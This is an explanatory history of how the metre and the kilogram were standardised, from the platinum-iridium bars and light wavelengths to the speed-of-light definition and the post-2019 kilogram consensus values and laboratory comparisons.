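An international commission planning a new standard in the 1870s asked for a bar as close as possible to the platinum one. A metre corrected to fit the meridian would have been one part in 5,000 longer, or two metres in every ten kilometres. Every existing scale would have needed a correction, and a better survey might have changed the length again. The French hydrographer de Vanssay de Blavous defended the result half a century later in *Units of Length*. He considered it a "capital" advantage that physicists and surveyors could compare all their measurements,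 and thought it mattered little that the meridian was a few thousand metres longer than the metre's designers had intended.

The platinum metre was the full length of the bar, so wear at the ends would shorten it. The new metre was the distance between two engraved lines. The London firm Johnson Matthey made thirty bars from an alloy of 90% platinum and 10% iridium, which is much harder than pure platinum. Their X-shaped cross-section made them stiff, and the lines were positioned, as on the British yard, to protect the measured length from the effects of bending. Bar No. 6 matched the old platinum metre as closely as anyone could measure, and in 1889 the first General Conference on Weights and Measures declared it the international prototype.

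The other bars went out as national standards, each with a certificate of its length. No. 27, sent to the United States, was 1.6 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) shorter than the prototype, with an uncertainty of 0.2 µm. A known difference like this is harmless because users can allow for it. According to Judson's *Weights and Measures Standards of the United States* (1963), No. 27 was the American standard of length from 1893 to 1960.

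The declaration of 1889 gave one condition of use, the temperature of melting ice. In 1927, 38 years later, the conference added more of the procedure to the definition. It specified normal atmospheric pressure, the lines to measure between, and two supporting cylinders at least a centimetre thick, level with each other and 571 mm apart.

Metrologists compared the whole set of national bars with the prototype again only once, between 1921 and 1936. They concluded that the bars had preserved the metre to within 0.2 µm, or one part in five million. The uncertainty on the original American certificate was at least that large, so any change in the bars' relative lengths was too small to distinguish from errors in the first measurements.

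### Change in an object that is correct by definition

A bar can only be compared with something else. Suppose the prototype has length P and a copy has length C. A comparison gives the difference, C − P. If both bars then shrink by the same amount s, the next comparison gives

(C − s) − (P − s) = C − P

and nobody notices anything. More copies provide more differences, but s cancels out of every one.

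Copies are much better at exposing a change in one bar. In April 1855 Sheepshanks measured a steel bar against Bronze 28, first directly and then by way of four iron bars, and the two results disagreed by about 0.0001 inch. He became convinced that Bronze 28 had shortened, and considered throwing away years of work. If he was right, every other bar should now have looked longer beside it. He and an assistant remeasured 27 bronze bars. Some looked longer and some shorter, and the average change was under 0.00002 inch. Airy concluded that Bronze 28 really had shrunk for a few weeks and then mostly recovered, for reasons he could not guess. The test ruled out a lasting change in Bronze 28 alone, but it could not have detected a slow shrinkage that all the bronze bars shared.

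Baily had guarded against hidden damage when he chose the alloy. He hung weights from sample bars and rejected a tough bronze that stayed bent after he removed the weights. He preferred a brittle one that "would rather break than bend", because a slight permanent bend, unlike a break, might go unnoticed for decades.

The yard seems to have shrunk anyway. The Evening Post's *Slowly Changing* (1930) summarised an official re-examination between 1922 and 1927, which found the bar about 0.0002 inch shorter than in 1852. That is roughly 5 µm, about 25 times the limit that metrologists later set on changes among the metre bars. According to the US Metric Association, the shortening was already measurable in the nineteenth century, and in 1893 the United States stopped trying to keep its yard equal to the British one and defined its own by the metre. Under British law the bar was still exactly one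 yard long, so its shrinkage would have made everything else measure slightly longer.

Comparisons with the metre support a smaller figure. de Vanssay de Blavous gives the official ratio of 1898 as 39.370113 inches to the metre and a later measurement as 39.370137. If the metre had stayed the same, the yard had shortened by

36 × (39.370137 − 39.370113) / 39.370 ≈ 0.00002 inch,

a tenth of the change reported in 1930. De Vanssay could not tell whether even this was real shrinkage, which other bronze standards had shown, or an error of observation. Nor do older measurements fill the gap. A British comparison of 1866 gave 39.370432 inches, which at face value would mean that the yard grew by 0.0003 inch before 1898. The international prototype did not yet exist in 1866, so the older metre standards are a likely source of the discrepancy. Perhaps the yard did most of its shrinking in its first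 few decades, as a newly cast bar might, or perhaps one of the figures is wrong. The evidence that it shrank is better than the evidence of how much.

Even the larger figure is only about a sixteenth of the error that Kater's air correction would have put into a rebuilt yard, so a drifting bar was still the better standard in 1855. Its disadvantage was that the drift was not visible, and its keepers had to compare the bar with others to detect it.

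By the 1920s, experts were concerned that a standard and all its copies could change together. Those who re-examined the yard also examined the standard pound, and the Evening Post reports that they could not rule out that the pound and its copies were all losing mass. The metre bars could have changed together too, because one firm had made them all from one alloy. Their agreement to within 0.2 µm is strong evidence that no single bar had changed length on its own, but much weaker evidence that the metre was the same length in 1936 as in 1889.

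The physicist Michael Faraday suggested a way around this in 1847, before the new yard was finished. He wrote to Airy that it might be very useful later to have the yard marked on several different metals, since "twenty years seem to do or tell a great deal". Different metals are less likely to shrink at the same rate. Sheepshanks made bars of brass, copper, iron and steel as well as bronze.

Sheepshanks also wanted to use some of the bars as pendulums. He planned to hang each one from a knife edge in a vacuum, time its swings, and repeat the experiment years later. If a bar had shortened by 0.0002 inch per yard, it would gain about a quarter of a second a day. Constant errors would have mattered little, because the same bar would swing in the same place each time. He had the vacuum chamber built and showed it to the committee, but never carried out the experiment.

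## How wavelengths of light replaced the metre bar, 1877 to 1983

In 1877 Charles Sanders Peirce of the United States Coast Survey told a meeting of European surveyors that they could check metal bars against wavelengths of light, rather than against gravity as Sheepshanks had planned. His distrust of metal looked justified the next year, when a colleague took to London the bronze copy of the yard that Britain had given the United States. The copy had shortened by 0.00016 inch against the British standard in 25 years, according to Lenzen (1965), in *The Contributions of Charles S. Peirce to Metrology*.

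The French physicist Jacques Babinet had suggested using light as a standard of length in the late 1820s, and James Clerk Maxwell later proposed the yellow light of sodium. Crease notes that Maxwell recommended such a standard to authors who expected their writings to be "more permanent" than the earth. Peirce was the first to try the measurement.

### Measuring a wave with a ruled plate

Peirce used a diffraction grating, a plate with thousands of fine parallel grooves. Light of one colour leaves the plate strongly only in directions where the waves from neighbouring grooves are in step. This happens when the path from one groove is longer than the path from the next by a whole number of wavelengths, n. If the grooves are a distance d apart and the light turns through an angle θ, then

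nλ = d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength. Anyone who measures d and θ can calculate λ.

The gratings came from Lewis Rutherfurd, a wealthy amateur astronomer in New York, whose ruling machine ran on water from the city pipes. His finest plates had about 681 grooves per millimetre, spaced 1.469 micrometres (µm) apart. Peirce chose a green line in the sun's spectrum with a wavelength of about 0.5625 µm. Such a plate forms the line's first image at an angle θ where sin θ = 0.5625/1.469 = 0.383, so θ is about 22.5°.

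The metre enters this calculation through d. Peirce compared the spacing of the grooves with glass scales, which he had calibrated against a brass metre from Berlin. Each step added errors. Irregularities in the screw of the ruling machine produced "ghosts", faint false lines on either side of the real ones. Peirce developed a theory of the ghosts and corrected for them, but he remained unsure of his thermometer and of how much the glass expanded. Louis Bell, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, later found a flaw in the main grating that caused an error of one part in 55,000, and nobody was certain of the brass metre's exact length. After corrections for both, Peirce's wavelength fell by about one part in 34,000. An error of that proportion in a metre would be 0.03 mm, about 150 times the 0.2 µm uncertainty that metrologists later gave for the metre bars.

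Peirce replied in an 1899 letter that the flaw did not affect his main purpose, "as long as the plate can be used again". He was right about repeated comparisons between one bar and one plate. But only the owner of the plate could make them, so his method still depended on an artefact.

Agreement between grating measurements was also poor evidence that they were right. Bell's colleague Henry Rowland combined five measurements of the wavelength of a yellow sodium line. He gave the greatest weights, 10 and 5, to the results of Bell and Peirce, both 5896.20 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) after correction, and a weight of 2 to a German result of 5895.90. *A Review of Fabry and Perot discoveries* (Georgelin and Amram, 1995) reports that Rowland's scale differed from later, better measurements by about one part in 30,000. That puts the line near 5895.96, much closer to the German value.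 Bell's and Peirce's results were not independent, because Peirce's figure had been corrected for a flaw that Bell found.

### Counting waves with mirrors

Albert Michelson, a physicist in Cleveland, had read Peirce's reports and saw a way to avoid the ruled plate. He and Edward Morley had built an interferometer to look for the earth's motion through the ether, the substance that physicists then thought carried light. The instrument splits a beam in two, sends the halves to separate mirrors and brings them back together. Where the returning waves are in step the observer sees a bright band, or fringe, and where they are out of step a dark one. If one mirror moves back by half a wavelength, its beam travels a whole wavelength further, there and back, and the view passes once from bright to dark to bright. An observer who counts N such changes knows that the mirror has moved a distance

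L = Nλ/2

In red light, a metre is about three million fringes. Nobody could count them all directly, because the fringes fade as the two paths become unequal. Every lamp emits waves of slightly different lengths, which fall out of step over a long distance.

Metrologists therefore measured short gauges first, worked up to longer ones, and used remainders to replace much of the counting. Suppose a 3 cm stick laid repeatedly along a shelf leaves 2 cm over, and a 4 cm stick leaves 1 cm. The shelf could be 5, 17 or 29 cm long, and a glance is enough to tell which. Light of several colours works the same way. Each colour leaves a different fraction of a fringe, and only one length near the rough estimate fits all the fractions.

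In 1892 Michelson took a new interferometer to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the laboratory near Paris that kept the metre bar. Over two years he and the laboratory's director, René Benoît, measured the bar in wavelengths of cadmium's red spectral line, the sharpest line then known. They found that a metre contained 1,553,163.5 of these wavelengths.

Benoît repeated the comparison in 1906 with the Marseille physicists Charles Fabry and Alfred Perot, who had invented a different interferometer to measure the tiny gap between two metal plates in an electrical experiment. In their instrument, light bounces many times between two lightly silvered glass plates that face each other, which makes the fringes much narrower and easier to locate. The comparison gave 1,553,164.13 wavelengths. Penzes's *Time Line for the Definition of the Meter* mistakenly attributes this figure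 to Michelson.

The two results differ by 0.63 of a wavelength, or 0.4 µm in a metre. Crease credits Michelson with an accuracy of one part in ten million, but the difference is four times that. Damp air is a likely cause. The 1906 figure is for dry air, and light waves are slightly longer in damp air, so fewer of them fit into a metre. The moisture in an ordinary room is enough to explain a difference of this size.

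Even without that explanation, the comparison provided the check that Peirce had wanted. Measuring metre bars against a wavelength can reveal a change that all the bars share, which comparing them with one another cannot. If the bars had all shrunk together between 1893 and 1906, the number of waves in a metre would have fallen. It rose slightly, and the size of the rise limits any change in the bars' length to no more than about 0.4 µm, unless two errors happened to cancel.

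The second measurement tested the method, though not fully independently. *A new apparatus for determining the relationship between wave-lengths of light*, a paper on a later comparison, reports that the 1906 team used different methods from Michelson's. However, Benoît took part in both measurements, and both teams measured the same bar. Other laboratories later confirmed the value.

### Why cadmium did not become the standard

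In 1927 the United States proposed defining the metre by the wavelength of the cadmium line. The metrologists kept the metre bar as the standard of length, but they let spectroscopists, who measure the wavelengths of light, define the ångström by the cadmium line. That way, published wavelengths would not change whenever somebody remeasured the bar.

There was good reason for caution. *The International Bureau of Weights and Measures 1875-1975* (Page and Vigoureux, 1975) describes how one candidate line after another proved impure. Sodium's yellow light turned out to be two lines whose wavelengths differed by about a thousandth. Mercury's green line, the next candidate, was a cluster of lines spread over a ten-thousandth of a wavelength. From 1921 Albert Pérard, a physicist at BIPM, measured lines from seven elements over different distances and found that each wavelength seemed to change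 slightly with the distance, which a pure wave's would not do. The red cadmium line showed this effect less than others, but Pérard still opposed its adoption. A metre based on it would have depended slightly on the length of the gauge being measured.

Physicists later found the causes. A natural element is usually a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, and each isotope emits at a slightly different wavelength. The lines of cadmium's isotopes nearly coincide, so Michelson saw only one. In some isotopes the nucleus is also magnetic, which splits the line further. The atoms in a lamp are also moving, so those approaching the observer appear to emit shorter waves and those moving away appear to emit longer ones.

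A better lamp would therefore need a single isotope with a non-magnetic nucleus, whose atoms were heavy enough to move slowly and could glow at a low temperature. Nobody could make one until about 1950, when separated isotopes became available. Laboratories then compared cadmium 114, mercury 198 and two isotopes of krypton, and the orange line of krypton 86 proved the sharpest.

### The krypton metre

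On 14 October 1960 the General Conference on Weights and Measures defined the metre as 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of that orange line in a vacuum. The conference considered the bar no longer accurate enough and wanted a "natural and indestructible standard" (CGPM, 1960). It also ordered BIPM to keep the old bar.

Nobody obtained the number by laying krypton waves along the metre bar. BIPM and other laboratories compared krypton's wavelength with cadmium's, relied on the accepted value for cadmium from 1906, and used a standard formula to convert from air to a vacuum. In outline,

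krypton waves per metre = cadmium waves per metre × (cadmium wavelength ÷ krypton wavelength)

with both wavelengths in a vacuum. The 1960 metre therefore matched the bar through a measurement that was already 54 years old. The last digits were finer than the bar could justify. One hundredth of a krypton wavelength is 6 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), but BIPM's best comparator measured the difference between two good bars to only about 100 nm. A definition ending in .83 would have fitted the bar just as well.

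Like the British Act of 1824, the definition described an ideal, in this case an undisturbed atom, which no lamp contains. But this time the metrologists also published instructions for the lamp. Users had to cool it to −210 °C, pass a specified current through a narrow tube, and look at it from a specified end. Pressure in the gas and the drift of atoms in the current both shift the wavelength, and under these conditions the two shifts cancel to within one part in 100 million, the uncertainty that the experts originally accepted.

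### A fault in the krypton line

A spectral line covers a range of wavelengths, but a length standard must be based on one. If the line is symmetrical, the choice is easy because the brightest point is also the centre. In 1962, two years after the krypton line was adopted as the standard, BIPM found that it was slightly asymmetrical.

In 1973 Barger and Hall, in *Wavelength of the 3.39-μm laser-saturated absorption line of methane*, compared an infrared laser with a krypton lamp, using pairs of mirrors set at several distances between 4.67 and 19.56 cm. The laser's measured wavelength should have been the same at every distance, but it varied. The variation shrank about tenfold when they treated the krypton line as a main line with a companion about 6% as strong.

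Barger and Hall still could not give a single value for the laser's wavelength, because the definition did not specify which point on the line had the official wavelength. The laser's wavelength was 33,922.31404 ångströms if that point was the brightest one, and 33,922.31376 if it was the "centre of gravity", the average position of all the light in the line. The two values differ by 8.3 parts in a billion, or about 8 nm in a metre. The speed of light they calculated from the same measurement was therefore either 299,792,458.7 or 299,792,456.2 metres per second.

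BIPM's *Comité Consultatif pour la Définition du Mètre* (1973) records that experts discussed the problem that June. Some laboratories had found the asymmetry, but those in Braunschweig and Leningrad had not. No theory explained it, and the experts suspected the lamp more than the atoms. Gas might have been flowing one way along the middle of the tube and the other way near its walls, in which case the effect would depend on how each laboratory lined up its optics.

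The committee put continuity first. An analysis at BIPM had shown that a typical precise measurement fell about midway between the two candidate points, so most laboratories were already using nearly the same metre without having agreed on one. Six laboratories had measured the wavelength of lasers stabilised with iodine vapour, and every result was within 3 parts in a billion of the average. The committee thought this agreement might be partly luck, so it set the uncertainty at 4 parts in a billion.

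This fault resembles Kater's error about the air, because in both cases a better experiment revealed an effect unknown to those who chose the number. But the air error was about twelve times the largest deviation among Kater's own results. With krypton, the difference was 8 parts in a billion, less than the 10 that the experts had allowed for in 1960. The results of the six laboratories also spanned a range some 30,000 times smaller, in proportion, than the gap between Sabine's pendulum and Kater's corrected one. The asymmetry limited how much further the lamp could improve, but it did not force anyone to abandon krypton.

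### Fixing the speed of light

Lasers offered much purer light than krypton lamps. Krypton fringes almost vanish when one path is 0.9 metres longer than the other, but laser fringes can remain clear over kilometres. However, a laser's wavelength depends on the distance between its mirrors, so a laser alone is not a good standard. Page and Vigoureux report that even lasers adjusted to the peak output of their own gas drifted over several years, apparently because helium leaked through the glass, and needed regular calibration. Such a laser is an artefact standard. Physicists made it procedural by tuning it to molecules that anyone can obtain. They put iodine vapour or methane in the beam and adjusted the mirrors until the light matched a wavelength that those molecules absorb.

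The obvious next step was to replace krypton's wavelength with a laser's. Another possibility appeared when a team in Colorado measured the frequency of the methane laser, the number of waves it emits per second, by linking it to atomic clocks. For any wave,

speed = frequency × wavelength

The frequency was known to about 0.6 and the wavelength to 3.5 parts in a billion. Nearly all the uncertainty in the speed of light therefore came from the krypton metre, which physicists could not realise as precisely as they could measure light.

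The 1973 committee recommended 299,792,458 metres per second as the speed of light but thought it too early to redefine the metre. Astronomers, who were timing laser pulses to the Moon, asked that this value stay the same for ten or twenty years. Making the value exact was the surest way to grant that request. In October 1983 the General Conference (CGPM, 1983) defined the metre as the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. CGPM had already noted that this would cause no appreciable jump in the unit, given the uncertainty of the krypton standard. Jennings, Drullinger and colleagues (1987) confirmed this with visible light in *The Continuity of the Meter*. They measured the speed of light in krypton metres as 299,792,458.6 metres per second. This differs from the defined value by 0.6 metres per second, and the krypton standard's uncertainty allowed a difference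 of 1.2.

Nobody can now discover a new value for the speed of light in metres per second, just as nobody could once find the metre bar to be the wrong length. The definition also makes length depend on time, which the French commissioners of 1791 had objected to in the pendulum. By 1983 this dependence reduced accuracy very little, because atomic clocks were far more accurate than any measurement of length.

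Most laboratories use a laser of known frequency rather than timing a flash of light over a metre. They divide the speed of light by the laser's frequency to get its wavelength, then count fringes as before. BIPM publishes a list of approved light sources, with the frequency, wavelength, uncertainty and operating conditions of each. The krypton lamp is still on the list. Its wavelength was exact by definition in 1960, but BIPM now gives it as a measured value, 605,780,210.3 millionths of a nanometre, with an uncertainty of 0.8. The 1960 definition implies 605,780,210.6, so the two agree to about half a part in a billion.

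The table below shows how much the metre had improved. Nobody seems to have stated an uncertainty for the platinum bar of 1799, so for that bar it gives the difference from a similar bar made at the time, as reported in 1864.

| Date | Realisation of the metre | Uncertainty or disagreement in one metre |
|---|---|---|
| 1799 | Platinum bar | 3,300 nm, difference from a similar bar (Lenzen) |
| 1889 | Platinum-iridium bar | 200 nm, from the American copy's certificate |
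| 1893 to 1906 | Cadmium light, measured against the bar | 400 nm, difference between the two results |
| 1960 | Krypton lamp, as first accepted | 10 nm (BIPM) |
| 1973 | Krypton lamp, after laboratories compared results | 4 nm (BIPM) |
| 1983 | Laser tied to iodine, with known frequency | 0.16 nm (Jennings and colleagues) |

The last two rows exaggerate the gain. The 4 nm is a cautious limit of three standard deviations, while the usual measure, one standard deviation, is about 1.3 nm. Jennings and colleagues describe the improvement as tenfold. The cadmium row matters more for the history because in 1906 light was not yet clearly more accurate than the bar. Replacing the bar then would have added permanence but little or no accuracy.

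### Why light succeeded where the pendulum had failed

A krypton atom emits the same wavelength in Tokyo as in Paris, so far as anyone has been able to measure, whereas gravity differs between the two. People who measured length with light therefore didn't have to agree on a latitude, correct to sea level or estimate the density of the rock below. They still had to correct for air, which shortens light waves by about one part in 3,600, twice Kater's correction for buoyancy. But BIPM could measure the effect of air with an instrument beside the gauge, while Kater had to calculate it from an incomplete theory.

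Even though wavelengths are the same everywhere, bad lamps, flawed gratings or the complexity of cadmium's light could still have made the metre wrong. Physicists found those faults because many teams repeated the work with different equipment, and had time to do so before anything depended on the result. Parliament wrote Kater's pendulum into law only six years after he published his first result, before anyone had caught his error about the air. In contrast, 67 years passed between Michelson's work with Benoît and the 1960 definition of the metre by wavelength. The bar remained the legal standard throughout, and each new comparison tested both the bar and the light.

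Little of this delay was deliberate. The bars were good enough for most users, and the lamp that metrologists needed did not exist until the 1950s. If the conference had accepted cadmium in 1927, it would have adopted a line that Pérard already knew was impure. But because of the delay, laboratories had measured industrial gauges with light for forty years before light became the standard, and had found many of its faults while they could still check it against the bar.

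## The kilogram since 2019: a definition by procedure, still linked by metal weights

The kilogram was defined by a metal object for almost sixty years longer than the metre was. Until 20 May 2019 it was the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, which BIPM kept in a safe near Paris with six official copies. Other copies went to national laboratories. Over time, the copies seemed to grow heavier than the original. Wikipedia's *Timeline of International Kilogram Prototypes* gives the divergence as about 50 micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram) over a century, a figure that apparently covers only the official copies. This is roughly the mass of a grain of table salt, or 50 parts in a billion of a kilogram.

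"No one really knows why" the cylinder and its copies diverged in mass, according to the caption of a BIPM photograph, *the International Prototype of the Kilogram*. The copies may have gained mass, or the cylinder may have lost it. When BIPM's staff took the cylinder out again in 2014, the divergence had almost stopped. The average difference from the six official copies had changed by only 1 µg in about 25 years. Washing the cylinder removed about 17 µg, a third of the whole divergence. The main problem was therefore the lack of anything independent to measure the cylinder against, rather than a steady loss of mass, which nobody could demonstrate.

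### From the Planck constant to a weight

The new definition uses the Planck constant, h, which relates the energy of a particle of light to its frequency. Its unit combines the kilogram with the metre and the second:

h = 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m²/s

Because the metre and second already had procedural definitions, giving the Planck constant, h, an exact value also fixed the size of the kilogram, much as an exact speed of light had fixed the metre. Metrologists chose the value to match the old cylinder as closely as they could. The change moved an uncertainty of one part in 100 million from h to the cylinder, whose mass had been exactly one kilogram by definition and was now uncertain by 10 µg (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022, *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition*).

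The kilogram is defined by the Planck constant, h, so laboratories need an experiment to determine the mass of a physical weight in terms of h. Two methods are accurate enough.

The Kibble balance compares the weight of an object with a magnetic force. Operators hang a mass m from a balance and hold it up with a coil of wire in a magnetic field. They adjust the electric current I until the two forces are equal:

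mg = BLI

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, B is the strength of the field and L is the length of the wire. B and L are hard to measure accurately, so the operators take the mass off, move the coil through the same field at a speed v, and measure the voltage U that this generates:

U = BLv

Combining the two equations removes B and L:

m = UI/(gv)

The Planck constant, h, enters through the electrical measurements. One quantum device produces voltages in multiples of h/2e, where e is the charge of an electron, and another has a resistance that is a simple fraction of h/e². U times I equals the product of two voltages divided by a resistance, so e cancels and h remains.

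Gravity appears in the formula, as it did in Kater's, but it is less of a problem here. The Act of 1824 relied on gravity to replace a lost yard, so a different value of g would have produced a different yard. Operators of a Kibble balance measure gravity on site and allow for it, so two laboratories with different gravity should still obtain the same kilogram.

The other method counts the atoms in a sphere of silicon. Kuramoto, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of the kilogram using 28Si-enriched spheres at NMIJ*, describe how Japan's national institute does it. Silicon atoms in a crystal form a regular pattern of tiny cubes, with eight atoms to a cube. If the sphere has volume V and each cube has sides of length a, then

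mass of sphere = (8V/a³) × mass of one atom

Physicists can calculate the mass of one atom very accurately from the Planck constant, h, and other constants. They find the sphere's volume, V, by using lasers to measure its diameter in 1,450 directions, each to within 0.6 nanometres. An earlier X-ray experiment measured a, the edge length of the crystal's unit cell.

Isotopes caused trouble here, as they had in lamps for the metre. Natural silicon is a mixture of three isotopes, and uncertainty about their proportions limited the result to about one part in ten million. An international project therefore made crystals that were 99.99% silicon-28. The laboratory also has to measure the sphere's thin skin of oxide, carbon compounds and water separately, which weighs about 100 µg. The final uncertainty is 23 µg.

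In practice, the silicon method still depends on a few particular objects. Laboratories in Japan, Germany and Taiwan use spheres cut from scarce enriched crystals, and all three rely on a single institute in Turin to measure the atomic spacing. The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), the international committee of experts on mass, recorded a warning in its *Report of the 20th meeting* (2025) that this is a "potential single point of failure".

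### Eight results that did not agree

In 2017, two years before the new definition took effect, CCM reviewed the eight measurements that would be used to set the exact value of h. According to Stock and Davidson's *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (2026), some of them differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. A standard uncertainty is roughly the error a laboratory expects in its own result, so chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference. Stock and colleagues report that if the laboratories had used those experiments to realise the kilogram, their kilograms would have differed by up to 70 µg. That is more than the old cylinder and its copies had diverged in total.

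CCM asked laboratories with their own realisations not to use them to calibrate other people's weights until the results agreed to within their stated uncertainties, but it did not ask for the redefinition to be postponed. In the meantime, the laboratories would all use a "consensus value", an average of the realisations. In its detailed plan, CCM (2019) calls this average an "ersatz realization experiment".

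At first, the old cylinder still counted as one kilogram, with an added uncertainty of 10 µg. The first consensus value, which replaced this in February 2021, set the cylinder's mass at 1 kg − 2 µg. The second, in March 2023, set it at 1 kg − 7 µg. Both consensus values have an official uncertainty of 20 µg. CCM chose that figure rather than calculating it from the results. It matches the typical uncertainty of a well-developed experiment and covers most of the disagreement between the best experiments.

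### Comparing laboratories through metal weights

To check how well the realisations agree, each laboratory uses its own experiment to measure the mass of one or two ordinary one-kilogram weights, then sends them to BIPM, where staff compare them with each other and with BIPM's own working standards. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of the kilogram*, report on the third such comparison, which ran from 2024 to 2025. Ten laboratories sent 18 weights, and BIPM measured 468 differences between pairs.

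The uncertainty of this weighing was about 1.5 µg for weights measured in a vacuum, while the uncertainties of the realisations ranged from 12 to 54 µg. CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) explains that weighing two similar objects means measuring one small difference, whereas a realisation combines many absolute measurements, each with its own error.

Metal weights can still produce misleading results. China's institute sent two that it had measured with the same apparatus, but their results disagreed by 195 µg. Neither the institute nor BIPM could find a clear cause, though the steel weight may have lost mass after leaving the apparatus. The institute agreed to withdraw the steel weight. If it had sent only that one, the other participants might have concluded that its whole experiment was faulty.

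BIPM's working standards, twelve platinum-iridium cylinders, link one comparison to the next. Without them, nobody could tell whether a change since the last comparison came from a laboratory's result or from the reference. They serve the same purpose as anchor items in testing, which are questions kept unchanged between versions of a test so that scores can be compared.

To limit wear, BIPM divides the twelve into three groups. It uses six throughout the year to calibrate other countries' weights. It checks those six once a year against a second group of three, and checks the second group every five years against the last three, which it washes before use and otherwise leaves alone. The cylinders gain about 1 µg a year, mostly from contamination, but this is harmless if BIPM measures the gain and corrects for it. The check in 2024 showed that the values in use were 3 µg too high. Stock and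 Davidson put the uncertainty of the maintained unit at 5 µg for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

Comparing the three groups reveals changes caused by use, but it would not reveal a change shared by all twelve cylinders, which would cancel out of every comparison, as it did with the metre bars. Only the realisations can test for a shared change, and so far they are not accurate enough to detect one of a few micrograms.

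The table shows the results of the three comparisons. A minus sign means that a weight's mass was lower when measured against the realisations than against BIPM's working standards. Laboratories with smaller uncertainties count more towards each average.

| Comparison | Laboratories | Average of realisations (µg) | Canada (µg) | Germany (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | −18.8 | −3.4 | −39.9 |
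| 2021 | 9 | −15.2 | +3.8 | −46.3 |
| 2024 | 10 | −10.7 | +9.5 | −18.5 |

### Working out the third consensus value

The rule for the consensus value is to take the plain mean of the last three averages:

(−18.8 − 15.2 − 10.7)/3 = −14.9 µg

The previous value was −7 µg, so this would have been a change of about 8 µg. CCM's plan allows it to limit any one change to 5 µg, so that the world's mass scale does not jump whenever an experiment changes or a new laboratory joins. The committee applied the limit, and since 1 March 2026 the official mass of the old cylinder has been

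1 kg − 7 µg − 5 µg = 1 kg − 12 µg

with an uncertainty of 20 µg. The uncertainty calculated from the three averages would have been only 4.7 µg.

The consensus value moved further from the old unit even though the realisations had been moving closer to it, from −18.8 to −10.7 µg. This happened because a 2016 trial comparison, which had put the cylinder at 1 kg + 12 µg, dropped out of the three-part mean. The new value is therefore due more to the loss of that result than to the laboratories' 2024 findings. If the next comparison also gives −10.7 µg, the mean will be −12.2 µg and the consensus value will hardly need to change.

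### The gap between Germany and Canada

The most serious disagreement has been between Canada, which uses a Kibble balance, and Germany, which uses silicon spheres. They reported the two smallest uncertainties in 2019 and 2021, so their results influenced the average most. In 2021 Canada's result made up 44% of the average and Germany's 27%. *CCM key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2023) called this "problematic".

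| Results | Gap (µg) | Uncertainty of the gap (µg) | Gap divided by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measurements of h | 41 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 2019 comparison | 37 | 17 | 2.2 |
| 2021 comparison | 50 | 18 | 2.8 |
| 2024 comparison | 28 | 18 | 1.6 |

If the stated uncertainties were right, a gap as large as the one in 2021 would occur by chance in about one in 180 comparisons, and a gap as large as the one in 2024 in about one in eight.

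All three sets of results passed the overall statistical test, even in 2021, because the other laboratories' uncertainties were so large that their results were consistent with almost any value. A test of the whole group can therefore miss a conflict between its two most precise members.

Neither method itself seemed to be at fault. In 2019 the American Kibble balance gave −18.5 µg and the Japanese silicon sphere −16.6 µg, a difference of 2 µg. Such close agreement was partly luck, since the uncertainties were above 20 µg. But Germany and Japan both used silicon and were 23 µg apart, so the German laboratory had reason to look for an error of its own.

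The German laboratory reviewed each step of its work. It also measured the same sphere as the Japanese laboratory, and the two agreed well on both the volume and the surface layer. The error was in the German analysis of X-rays from the surface of the spheres. The software had treated some of the oxygen signal as background, so the laboratory had underestimated the mass of the oxide layer. Correcting this added about 14 µg to the mass of each sphere. Old data indicated that the German results of 2019 and 2021 had a similar error.

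This was a real success, but the gap has narrowed less than it appears to in the table. Germany's result rose by 28 µg between 2021 and 2024, and the correction explains only about half of that. If the error was also 14 µg in the earlier comparisons, correcting it would reduce the gap to about 23 µg in 2019 and 36 µg in 2021. The 2024 gap of 28 µg falls between the two. The laboratories have removed one error, but on these figures there is no clear sign that the rest of the disagreement is shrinking. Germany's two travelling weights also gave results 14.5 µg apart in 2024, with similar differences in 2019 and 2021, and the Germans have not found the cause.

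The correction also affects the consensus value, because the official calculation used the original averages for 2019 and 2021. Germany's result made up about 34% of the first and 27% of the second. Adding 14 µg to it would change the averages to about −14.0 and −11.4 µg, and the mean of all three would be

(−14.0 − 11.4 − 10.7)/3 ≈ −12.0 µg

The CCM adopted this value. The agreement is a coincidence, since the 5 µg limit has nothing to do with X-rays, but it suggests that the limit did no harm in this case.

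### Conditions for ending the arrangement

The CCM's 2019 plan sets out when laboratories may start using their own realisations. At least five realisations must have uncertainties of 40 µg or less, agree with the average, and give consistent results in two successive comparisons. At least three of the five must have uncertainties of 20 µg or less. The group must include both methods, so that a mistake in the theory of one does not go unnoticed. The consensus value must also be within 5 µg of the latest average.

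The last condition looks easy to meet, since the adopted value is only 1.3 µg from the 2024 average. The requirement for three very precise laboratories is harder. In 2024 only Canada, the United States and Germany had uncertainties below 20 µg, while Japan's was 21 µg. Unless Japan or another laboratory improves, the arrangement cannot end until both Canada and Germany qualify. Canada's result was 20.2 µg from the average, slightly more than the 19.8 µg that a common test of agreement, twice the standard uncertainty, would have allowed.

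The next comparison is due in 2027. At CCM's meeting in June 2025, Stuart Davidson, the chair of its working group on mass, said that all the conditions would probably be met if the laboratories' results agreed again. Qualifying laboratories could then calibrate weights from their own experiments. Most countries have no such experiment and would still depend on BIPM for calibrations. BIPM has not decided whether to base these on its own Kibble balance or on an international average, so some form of the consensus value may remain in use even after the laboratories' results agree.

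### Metal for continuity, experiments for checking

These results could support the commissioners of 1841, who thought a metal standard was more secure than any natural one. Seven years after the redefinition, laboratories still get their kilogram from metal weights. BIPM's cylinders keep their unit stable to within 5 µg, while the best realisation has an uncertainty of 12 µg and most have 20 µg or more. Official calibrations have become less certain, with BIPM giving a typical uncertainty of 21 µg against the consensus value, compared with 5 µg against the old cylinder.

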